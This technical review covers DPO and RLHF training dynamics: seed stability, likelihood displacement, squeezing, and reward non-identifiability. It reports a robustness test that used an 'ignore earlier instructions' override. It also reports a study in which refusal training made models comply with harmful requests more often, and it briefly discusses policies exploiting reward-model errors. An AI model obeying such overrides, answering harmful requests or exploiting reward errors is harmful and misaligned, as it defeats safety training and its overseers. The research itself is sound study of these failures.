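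Zhao, He and colleagues (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, 2026) also found stable results when they used DPO for a quite different task. They trained a model to reconstruct a text from an activation, a vector of numbers that a language model computes internally while reading the text. A second model used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, and a judge scored the answers between 0 and 1.

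Over five seeds, one round of DPO raised the gist score by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. The detail score rose by 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The average gain was positive for all six kinds of text in the test set, although it was smallest for Wikipedia and varied the most there relative to its size.

These runs probably used different preference data. Zhao and colleagues built the pairs from reconstructions sampled from the fine-tuned model, so if that model differed between seeds, the pairs would differ too. Different pairs would make the stability of the gains more impressive, but the five runs would not have been minimising the same loss.

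### Why stable scores can hide unstable probabilities

No published study seems to have measured how much the probabilities of unseen responses vary between DPO seeds in a language model. The agreement and reconstruction scores are poor substitutes, partly because they are averages. Zhao and colleagues scored 1,560 texts and found that the average gain varied by 0.010 between seeds. The gain on a single text could have varied much more. If the gain on each text varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4, independently of the other texts, the average would still vary by only 0.4/√1560, or 0.010.

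The same arithmetic applies to the 100 survey questions that Liu and colleagues tested. If the answers to 21 of them were independent coin tosses in every run and the other 79 never changed, the agreement score would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as it did for DPO on Llama and Qwen. But answers to different questions probably change together, in which case fewer than 21 changed. The reported figures are not enough to tell which is true.

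The agreement score also leaves out the answers that the DPO loss does not constrain. Some questions have up to five options, but each preference pair contains only two. Suppose a question has three options and DPO compares the first two. One run might give the three options probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, and another 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. The first option is 11 times as likely as the second in both runs, so the DPO loss is the same if they use the same reference policy. Both models pick the first option, so the agreement score is the same too. But the third option is ten times as likely in the first run as in the second.

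Liu and colleagues report how often the model's answer matched neither group, which on these questions means it picked an option outside the pair. On questions that the training data covered, this rate was higher after SFT and DPO than after SFT alone for all three models and all three ways of dividing the public (by party, education and religion). The increase was usually small, such as from 0.2% to 0.5% for Llama on the party questions. For Qwen on the education questions, the rate rose from 0.0% to 8.5%, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points across the label mixtures. These mixtures used the same prompts and answer pairs and differed only in their labels. How often a model picks uncompared options can therefore vary a lot between DPO runs, although these figures show variation across labels, not seeds.

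Models with similar scores can also behave differently on new prompts. Liu and colleagues tested Llama models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training by adding an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Models that had already leaned Democratic after the first stage switched on 11% of the relevant answers, while models that had been neutral at that point switched on 54%. The models include some trained with DPO before GRPO and some trained in the reverse order, so the result isn't specific to DPO.

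Zhao and colleagues also found problems that were not reflected in a good average score. With a Qwen3-4B model reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of DPO raised the overall score from 0.389 to 0.624, but the share of highly repetitive reconstructions also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%. In a separate test on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, with Llama reading its own activations, the reconstructions gave the patient's sex correctly 96% of the time before DPO and 70% after four rounds. A model that saw no reconstruction also got 70%. The researchers think accuracy fell because the rewards behind the preference pairs rarely concerned such attributes. Their seed comparison covers only gist and detail scores after one round, so it cannot show whether such changes would be the same in every run.

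Rare responses are even harder to see. A response with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 samples for its prompt. Sampling once per prompt could not show whether a change of seed had raised that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The probabilities of unseen responses might also be stable across runs, since runs from one checkpoint begin with the same neural tangent kernel. But that stability would come from the training procedure, not from the loss.

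### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint and use that checkpoint as the reference policy, so that all runs have the same loss function. It would vary one source of randomness, such as the order of the pairs, while holding the adapter initialisation and dropout fixed. A second set of runs could vary only the adapter initialisation. A few runs with identical settings would show how much variation comes from the hardware alone.

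The runs should stop at the same loss rather than after the same number of steps. Researchers should also compare the margins, because the null-space argument concerns policies whose margins agree pair by pair, and policies with the same average loss can have different margins. For example, two pairs with margins of 1 and 1 have the same average DPO loss as two pairs with margins of 0.2 and 3.55. IPO and soft labels make this comparison easier, since their losses are lowest only when every margin equals its finite target. With hard-label DPO, researchers could compare policies at equal loss, but none of them would be a minimiser.

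The main measurement would be the log-ratio h(y) for a fixed set of unseen responses. Computing it requires no sampling, because a language model can score any given text in a single pass. The set should include paraphrases of the preferred responses, answers from other models, refusals, answers in the wrong language and nonsense. It should also include responses sampled from each of the trained models, since training may have raised the probability of responses that the other categories miss. If h(y) varies much more between runs than the margins do, training is reaching different policies that fit the data equally well.

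Individual responses are usually so improbable that large changes in their log-ratios may not matter. The KL divergence between two trained policies measures how much the runs differ in practice. Researchers can estimate it by sampling responses from the first model and averaging the first model's log-probability minus the second's. They could also compare how often each model refuses or switches language. Ten runs would be reasonable, and for normally distributed results would give a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

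A first version of this experiment could use the tree, which would take little compute. Several randomly initialised networks could be trained until they all give almost the same probabilities to the 27 trajectories, with nearly one third for each demonstration. A single table of these probabilities would serve as the reference policy for every network. The networks would have the same loss and almost the same starting policy, but their weights would connect the trajectories in different ways.

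With IPO and β = 0.5, each network should end with the preferred trajectory about 7.4 times as likely as the dispreferred one. If every trajectory had its own logit, gradient descent would give the preferred trajectory 67%, the dispreferred one 9% and the third demonstration 24%. Each network's distance from these percentages would show the effect of its shared weights, and the spread between networks would show the effect of random initialization.

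Some of the data needed for a language-model version may already exist. Liu and colleagues plan to release the stored outputs behind all their reported numbers. If these include the score of every answer option, anyone could measure how much the probability of the uncompared options varied across the three seeds, which the agreement score leaves out. This would not isolate the effect of DPO, because the seeds did not share an SFT checkpoint.

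## Where does the probability go when language models are trained with DPO?

Developers often find that both responses in a pair become less likely during DPO while the loss keeps falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

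The loss permits displacement because it depends only on the margin. Suppose the probability of y_w falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of y_l falls from 0.4 to 0.02. With β = 1 and the starting policy as reference, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095, while the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.2 to 0.78.

Long responses have so little probability that the amount a preference pair loses is negligible. In Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 Medium run, a typical preferred response had a probability of about 10^−107 after the first epoch. Displacement matters in practice only if the many similar responses that the model might actually give also lose probability.

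Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses both fell, and so did the logarithm of the pair's total probability. They infer that similar responses probably also lost probability, which is plausible, but they did not measure them. They ran each configuration once, and 100 epochs is far more than usual. In their main experiments, DPO still raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 23.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 25.3.

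The probability that the vision-language model in *ACPO* assigned to preferred responses fell late in training but still finished above its starting level, so the model shows no displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Single-token responses make it easier to see where the probability goes. In each prompt, Razin and colleagues gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

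| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, another form of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
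| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of Sure |

The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless if the model now answers "yes" instead of "Yes". The smaller fall from 0.98 to 0.39 is worse, because some of the tokens that gained probability have the opposite meaning.

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training with many examples or long responses, or to the initial fine-tuning. These experiments show that it can occur with one training example and one-token responses. Razin and colleagues found similar results for models without the initial fine-tuning and for IPO.

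"Yes" can gain probability from a preference for "No" over "Never" because of how a language model computes its logits. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and has another vector W_z, the unembedding, for each token z. The logit of z is the inner product W_z·h. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This changes the logit of every other token z in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l).

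Suppose the unembeddings are single numbers: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". Let the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, and let only h change until the ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown tenfold. "Never" ends at 0.0005, "No" at 0.08 and "Yes" at 0.92. With β = 1 the loss is 0.095, the same as if the ratio had grown tenfold with the probability moving to "No" instead of "Yes".

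Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove that for one-token responses the preferred token always gains probability and the dispreferred one always loses it. They hold h fixed and train only the unembeddings, so each token has its own parameters, much like the separate logits discussed earlier. Their theorem is compatible with that of Razin and colleagues, who also train h, which all tokens share. Together, the two results show that displacement depends on which parameters training changes.

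### Coupled gradients and similar embeddings

Yuan and colleagues also derive a condition for responses of any length. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of gradient descent on one pair changes the log-probabilities by about

- C ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l ) for the preferred response,
- C ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² ) for the dispreferred response,

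where C = ηβσ(−m) is positive. Subtracting the second from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin cannot shrink. But the preferred response loses probability whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖².

For example, suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.2C and that of the dispreferred response by −2.8C. With a cosine of 0.4, the preferred response would gain 0.2C instead. The preferred response can lose probability only if g_l is longer than g_w, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. If g_w is longer, both responses can gain, as happened in one of their runs on TL;DR. A gain for the dispreferred response would be a problem in safety training, which aims to make that response less likely.

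These equations follow from the loss, but the gradients depend on the network and change during training. The gradients for the two responses can point the same way, partly because the responses share tokens. Suppose both responses continue with the word "sentiment", which has probability 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the dispreferred one. DPO pushes the word's logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in the first context and down by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the second. If the two contexts are so similar that the model uses the same logits for both, the word's logit falls by a net 0.1, and the preferred response becomes less likely at that position.

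Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of short statements. The correct response gained probability when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", but it lost probability when both ended in "sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the gradients was negative for the one-word responses and increased with the length of the shared ending.

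Razin and colleagues arrive at a similar condition using hidden embeddings. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same for the dispreferred one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, an expression of the same form as the CHES score, but with gradients in place of embeddings, determines whether the preferred response's probability falls. The two explanations therefore largely describe the same mechanism. The CHES score is cruder, but it needs only one forward pass over the data.

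To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all the models they tested, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the preferred responses' log-probability more, and training on low-scoring subsets raised it. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted these drops.

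Pairs with a longer dispreferred response tend to have a higher CHES score, because almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models. Some of the score's success may therefore come from length rather than similarity of meaning.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start with how DPO pushes down the probability of the dispreferred response. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one token in a softmax, it raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's own probability, so the most likely of the others gets the largest increase.

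Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D, pushed down | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D started with only 1%, so nearly all of A's ten-percentage-point gain comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the token being pushed down loses probability and that the most likely other token gains. Less likely tokens tend to lose probability too, but not always. This tendency is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the token being pushed down is already unlikely.

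DPO also pushes up the preferred response. Where the two responses first differ, both pushes act on the same next-token distribution, and their effects on the logits of all other tokens cancel, as with separate logits. After that point the responses have different contexts, so the pushes no longer cancel. The squeezing then happens in the contexts of the dispreferred response, and it can lower the preferred response's probability only through shared parameters. The squeezing effect helps to explain which tokens gain probability, but explaining why the preferred response loses it also requires something like coupled gradients.

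Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from either the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset or UltraFeedback. They tracked rephrasings of both responses, answers to other prompts and random sentences, and almost all of them lost probability during DPO. To find where the probability went, they took the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response and added up those tokens' log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For comparison, the log-probability of preferred responses rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning.

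The rise means that the model became much more certain of its next token, but not necessarily that any particular response became more likely, because each of these tokens follows the text of the preferred response rather than the model's own earlier choices. The researchers suggest that this certainty could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

They also tested the explanation by making the dispreferred response more likely before DPO, which should weaken squeezing if it is worst when that response is unlikely. They did this by fine-tuning a model on both responses of each pair, and the other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the usual procedure 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%.

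Later papers refine the account. Luo and colleagues trace squeezing to the residual, the gap between the model's predictions and the training target. In their analysis, the downward push enlarges this gap fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already rejects. DPO reduces the gradient for such pairs through the factor σ(−m), but often not by enough, according to the paper.

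### The three properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the same course of events under three names. The dispreferred response falls drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing it, and probability disperses to unseen responses. Their argument begins with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

(∂L/∂π(y_l)) / (∂L/∂π(y_w)) = −π(y_w)/π(y_l).

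If the preferred response y_w has probability 0.5 and the rejected response y_l has probability 0.001, the DPO loss is 500 times more sensitive to a small change in π(y_l) than to an equal change in π(y_w). As π(y_l) approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to π(y_l) goes to infinity when β is below 1, while the derivative with respect to π(y_w) goes to zero.

The ratio follows exactly from the loss, but it does not establish how training behaves, because gradient descent changes parameters, not probabilities. The imbalance disappears when the derivatives are taken with respect to the log-probabilities, since the two are then equal in size and opposite in sign, as they were for separate logits. Yan and colleagues explain the fall in the preferred response's probability by also assuming that the two responses share tokens and patterns, which is again a claim about the network.

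Their small experiment used four prompts, ten responses and a three-layer network. Preferred responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while the two responses that appeared in no pair gained probability. The effect was mild when both responses in a pair started with a fairly high probability of 0.12, and more pronounced when they started at 0.02.

Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with full marks was 32.2% before DPO. It rose to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the model itself and fell to 26.8% when neither did. The source of the responses mattered less for the 33-billion-parameter model, where the share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with the model's own responses and to 46.6% with outside ones. The data also differed in quality and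 style, so it is hard to attribute the gap to displacement alone.

Yan and colleagues expect the lost probability to disperse randomly over unseen responses, whereas under the squeezing effect it goes to responses that are already likely. The evidence favours a less random pattern than Yan and colleagues expect. Ren and Sutherland found that the most likely tokens gained probability, and in the one-token experiments the gains went to recognisable words such as "Yes" and "Maybe".

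### Refusal training that reduces refusals

In the most worrying case, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make models refuse harmful requests more often. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, and sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. They trained on 85% of the prompts.

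| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data included no competing goal such as helpfulness, since every prompt was unsafe and the labels favoured the refusal whenever only one of the two responses refused.

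For more than 70% of the prompts, however, both responses were refusals. The labels for these prompts recorded only which refusal was better, so the loss did not determine how likely harmful answers were. Training lowered the probability of the preferred refusals and similar ones, and some of that probability moved to answers that complied with the request.

Several variations of the experiment support the explanation based on similar responses. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model was not the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals reduced the refusal rate. Pairs of the same type tended to have higher length-corrected CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores, the refusal rate went up.

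The squeezing effect explains this experiment less well. The effect should be mild here because the model itself produced the dispreferred responses, so they are relatively likely, yet training on these pairs caused a large drop. When Razin and colleagues trained on responses that other models had written and humans had labelled, the preferred responses gained probability and the models did not become less safe. Displacement can therefore still occur with pairs sampled from the model if the two responses are too similar.

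Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement usually has such consequences. They note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

### Should preferred responses be expected to fall?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that some fall is a normal part of DPO. Their argument uses an identity that holds for every policy:

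E[β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where the average runs over responses drawn from the reference policy. This is the forward KL divergence, with the two policies in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. It is positive as soon as the policies differ, so the average implicit reward of the reference policy's own responses has to become negative.

Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the fine-tuning works well, the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference policy, and their average implicit reward should be close to −β KL(π_ref ‖ π). As expected, Rafailov and colleagues found with Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR that after supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both responses fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without supervised fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend,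 and that of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

The three-response example from the start shows that even ideal training produces such a fall. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the RLHF optimum changes them to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The log-ratio is +0.357 for A and −0.336 for both B and C. Their average under the reference policy is −0.059, even though A, the response with the highest reward, has gained probability.

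The argument is weaker when the preferred responses do not follow the reference distribution. If they come from a distribution p, their average log-ratio is KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π). This is negative only if DPO has moved the policy further from p than the reference policy was. Fine-tuning the reference policy rarely reproduces p exactly, so the preferred responses could also gain probability during DPO. The identity also covers all responses the reference policy could produce. A few thousand long training responses make up almost none of that policy's probability, so DPO could make every one of them more likely without violating the identity.

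The argument also doesn't cover all the known cases. Razin and colleagues found displacement in one-token experiments without prior fine-tuning. In their refusal experiment, the reference policy produced both responses of each pair, so the identity applies to the two together. An average log-ratio of +1 for preferred responses and −3 for dispreferred ones would satisfy it, and so would a fall in both.

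The identity also doesn't determine which responses gain probability. In the three-response example, swapping the probabilities of A and B gives the policy (2/7, 4/7, 1/7). The average log-ratio is still −0.059, but the policy now produces B twice as often as A, even though A has the higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO can lower the probability of all the training data in favour of responses outside it.

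## Does training a separate reward model avoid the problem?

RLHF learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, but fits a reward model before it trains the policy. The policy is often trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Policy training has a unique solution for each reward function, but fitting the reward model leaves the same dimensions free as DPO does.

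### One optimum for each reward function

For a given reward function, the RLHF objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, because the expected reward is linear in them and the KL penalty subtracts a strictly convex function. If two different policies tied for the highest score, their average would score higher, so there can be only one optimum.

In the running example, A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and rewards log 2, 0 and 0, and β = 1. The reference policy scores 0.277 and the policy that always answers A scores −0.223. Their average, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), scores 0.301, higher than either.

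Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but multiplying the rewards changes it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can produce different policies.

The uniqueness applies to probabilities, not to a network's parameters. A network may be unable to represent the average of two policies that it can represent, so two PPO runs against the same reward model can still produce different policies.

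### The preference pairs leave the reward open

The loss for a reward model is −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), averaged over the pairs. Adding a constant to every reward in one group of the comparison graph leaves this loss unchanged, but it changes the optimal policy unless all other groups get the same constant. *BA-DPO* proves a version of this for a model that allows for biased annotators. Even with the annotators' biases held fixed, the best-fitting rewards can differ by any function that takes the same value on both responses in every compared pair.

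Suppose labellers compare A with B without limit and never see C. The best-fitting rewards are then log 2 for A, 0 for B and any number at all for C (up to a shared constant). With β = 1, the RLHF optimum depends on that number as follows:

| Reward of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.652 | 0.326 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.149 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.961 |

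The policy in each row is the unique RLHF optimum for that row's reward function, and the reward model's loss is the same for all four reward functions. All four policies also minimise the population DPO loss. An error in the offset changes the policy more when β is small. Raising C's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds against A and B by 1.6 when β = 1, and by 148 when β = 0.1.

### A reward table leads to the same policy as DPO

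To isolate the effect of training a separate reward model, let that model be a table with one entry per response, all starting at zero. A gradient descent step on one pair raises r(y_w) by η_r σ(−m) and lowers r(y_l) by the same amount, where η_r is the learning rate and m = r(y_w) − r(y_l).

In DPO with separate logits, the corresponding step raises the logit of y_w by ηβσ(−m). Apart from a constant shared by all responses, the implicit reward is β times the change in the logit, so it rises by ηβ²σ(−m). If η_r = ηβ², the reward table and the implicit rewards follow the same path, step by step. The RLHF optimum for the table has the logits

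log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β,

which are exactly the logits that DPO has reached by then.

One example has three responses, each with a reference probability of one third, one pair with the soft label 10/11, and β = 1. The reward table ends with rewards of 1.151 for y_w, −1.151 for y_l and 0 for the unseen response. The RLHF optimum is then (0.71, 0.07, 0.22), the same policy that DPO reached in this setting. The two methods agree for any number of pairs, with hard or soft labels, and no matter when training stops, as long as RLHF's second stage finds the exact optimum.

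The unseen response has a reward of zero here only because its entry started at zero. If it had started at 2, training would never have changed it, and the RLHF optimum would give the unseen response a probability of 68%. DPO avoids having to choose a starting value because it starts at the reference policy, where all implicit rewards are zero. A neural reward model often starts with a randomly initialised output layer, so its scores have no such natural starting point.

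### Which policies does RLHF rule out?

Any advantage RLHF has must therefore come from something other than training a separate reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that PPO can reach fewer bad solutions than DPO. They prove that every policy PPO can find by exactly optimising a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some minimisers of the DPO loss this way.

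In one published example, the reference policy gives the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the data contain a single comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives y₃ a positive probability when the reference policy gives it none.

This argument depends on y₃ having a reference probability of exactly zero, which does not happen in a language model that can choose any token. If π and π_ref are both positive everywhere, π is the RLHF optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref), and that reward fits the preference pairs exactly as well as π does. So if the reward model can be any function, RLHF can also produce every such minimiser of the DPO loss. For example, if y₃ had a reference probability of one in a billion and β were 0.1, the RLHF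 optimum would make y₃ nine times as likely as y₁ if the reward model scored y₃ only 2.2 points higher than y₁.

Song and colleagues get a more robust separation by assuming that all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no KL penalty, and the average rewards of the two can differ by at most 2R′. Therefore

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

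The reference policy then has to cover only the policies within this distance. Song and colleagues call this local coverage and prove that RLHF falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of C_local times the reward model's root-mean-square error. C_local is the largest factor by which any policy within that distance raises a response's probability above its reference probability. DPO needs global coverage, a much stronger condition, because its implicit reward has no built-in bound.

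Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails in the same way if the learned reward for an unseen response goes to infinity. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. However, a finite bound may still be too loose to prevent the problem. If rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the optimal RLHF policy can multiply a response's probability under the reference policy by at most exp(2R′/β). This limit is about 485 million for R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, and about 10^43 for R′ = 5 with the same β.

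The benefit here comes from the bound on the KL divergence, which does not require a reward model. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee if one first discarded every policy that violates the bound. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* adds that their counterexample shows only that a bad policy with a small average error exists. It is unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy.

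### The KL penalty on the policy's own samples

During PPO training, developers estimate the KL divergence from responses that the current policy generates. If an unseen response becomes likely, it starts to appear in these samples. The reward model then scores it, and the KL penalty lowers its reward if the current policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does. The DPO loss doesn't score or penalize unseen responses in this way.

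Rafailov and colleagues call the reward-modelling objective "heavily under-constrained" for both RLHF and DPO, but consider this especially harmful in DPO because the implicit reward translates directly into a policy. In theory, a reward function determines the RLHF policy just as directly, but PPO may never find the optimum, and this can protect the policy from a bad reward model. For example, if the reward model wrongly gives a huge reward to a response with a reference probability of 10^−20, PPO will probably never sample that response and so never learn to exploit the error.

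Xu and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on a small problem with eight prompts, eight responses and preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this, but the reward model was a separate network, so the way it generalised could also explain part of the difference.

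### How reward models score unseen responses

A reward model can give an unseen response a definite score if its features relate that response to the ones labellers compared. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, and y₂ scores 1 higher than y₁. The features change by the same amount from y₂ to y₃ as from y₁ to y₂, so y₃ must score 1 higher than y₂.

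With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the RLHF optimum is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). DPO gives the same result if its logits use the same features. Both responses that labellers saw lose probability to one they never saw, which is desirable if the true reward follows these features. We cannot tell from the labels alone whether it does. A reward model with different features would extrapolate differently from the same comparison.

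In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that reward models that performed similarly on data like their training data gave very different rewards when used for alignment. Training a policy against one reward model did not raise the policy's score under another trained on the same data.

Combining several reward models into an ensemble reduced the problem. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single models. But policies could still exploit errors that all members shared. Disagreement among reward models is therefore a useful warning that the data do not determine a score, though models may also agree only because they extrapolate in the same way.

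A separate reward model also lets developers look for errors before they train a policy. They can score a range of unseen responses and collect more comparisons where the scores look wrong. With DPO, they can run this check only after training the policy.

Such checks can miss what happens during optimisation, because the policy moves towards responses that were not in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues studied attempts to remove a single bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward model. They prove that, even if the tester knows the true reward, no score on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or makes the policy worse.

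In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The researchers recommend also testing a corrected reward model on responses from policies optimised against it, and give the same advice for DPO's implicit rewards.

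### Comparisons on language models

Xu and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on larger tasks. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, they started both methods from the same Llama-2-7B model, which gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, and DPO raised it to 55.4%.

Better data closed most of this gap. After further supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised the figure to 80.8%, and removing pairs with two safe responses as well raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO, in which the model generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them, reached 99.9%. The iterative DPO model's answers were still much less helpful than PPO's, scoring −2.96 compared with 1.69. On the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of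 comparisons and DPO's in 30%.

PPO's largest advantage was in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, it raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO produced no correct programs. But PPO's reward here came from running the programs on test cases, so the result does not show that a reward model learned from preferences would avoid the problem. PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised the rate to 44.4%.

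These results favour well-tuned PPO, but they do not show that non-identifiability causes DPO's weaker performance, because PPO also trains on fresh samples, uses more computation and applies its KL penalty differently.

### When the policy cannot express the true reward

A separate reward model has a clearer advantage when the policy class is too limited to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO then minimises

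Σ n(y,y′) KL( p*(y,y′) ‖ p(y,y′) )

over the implicit rewards that the policy can express. Here n is the number of times labellers compared the two responses, p* is the true probability that y wins, and p is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors on some pairs, and the counts decide which errors weigh most.

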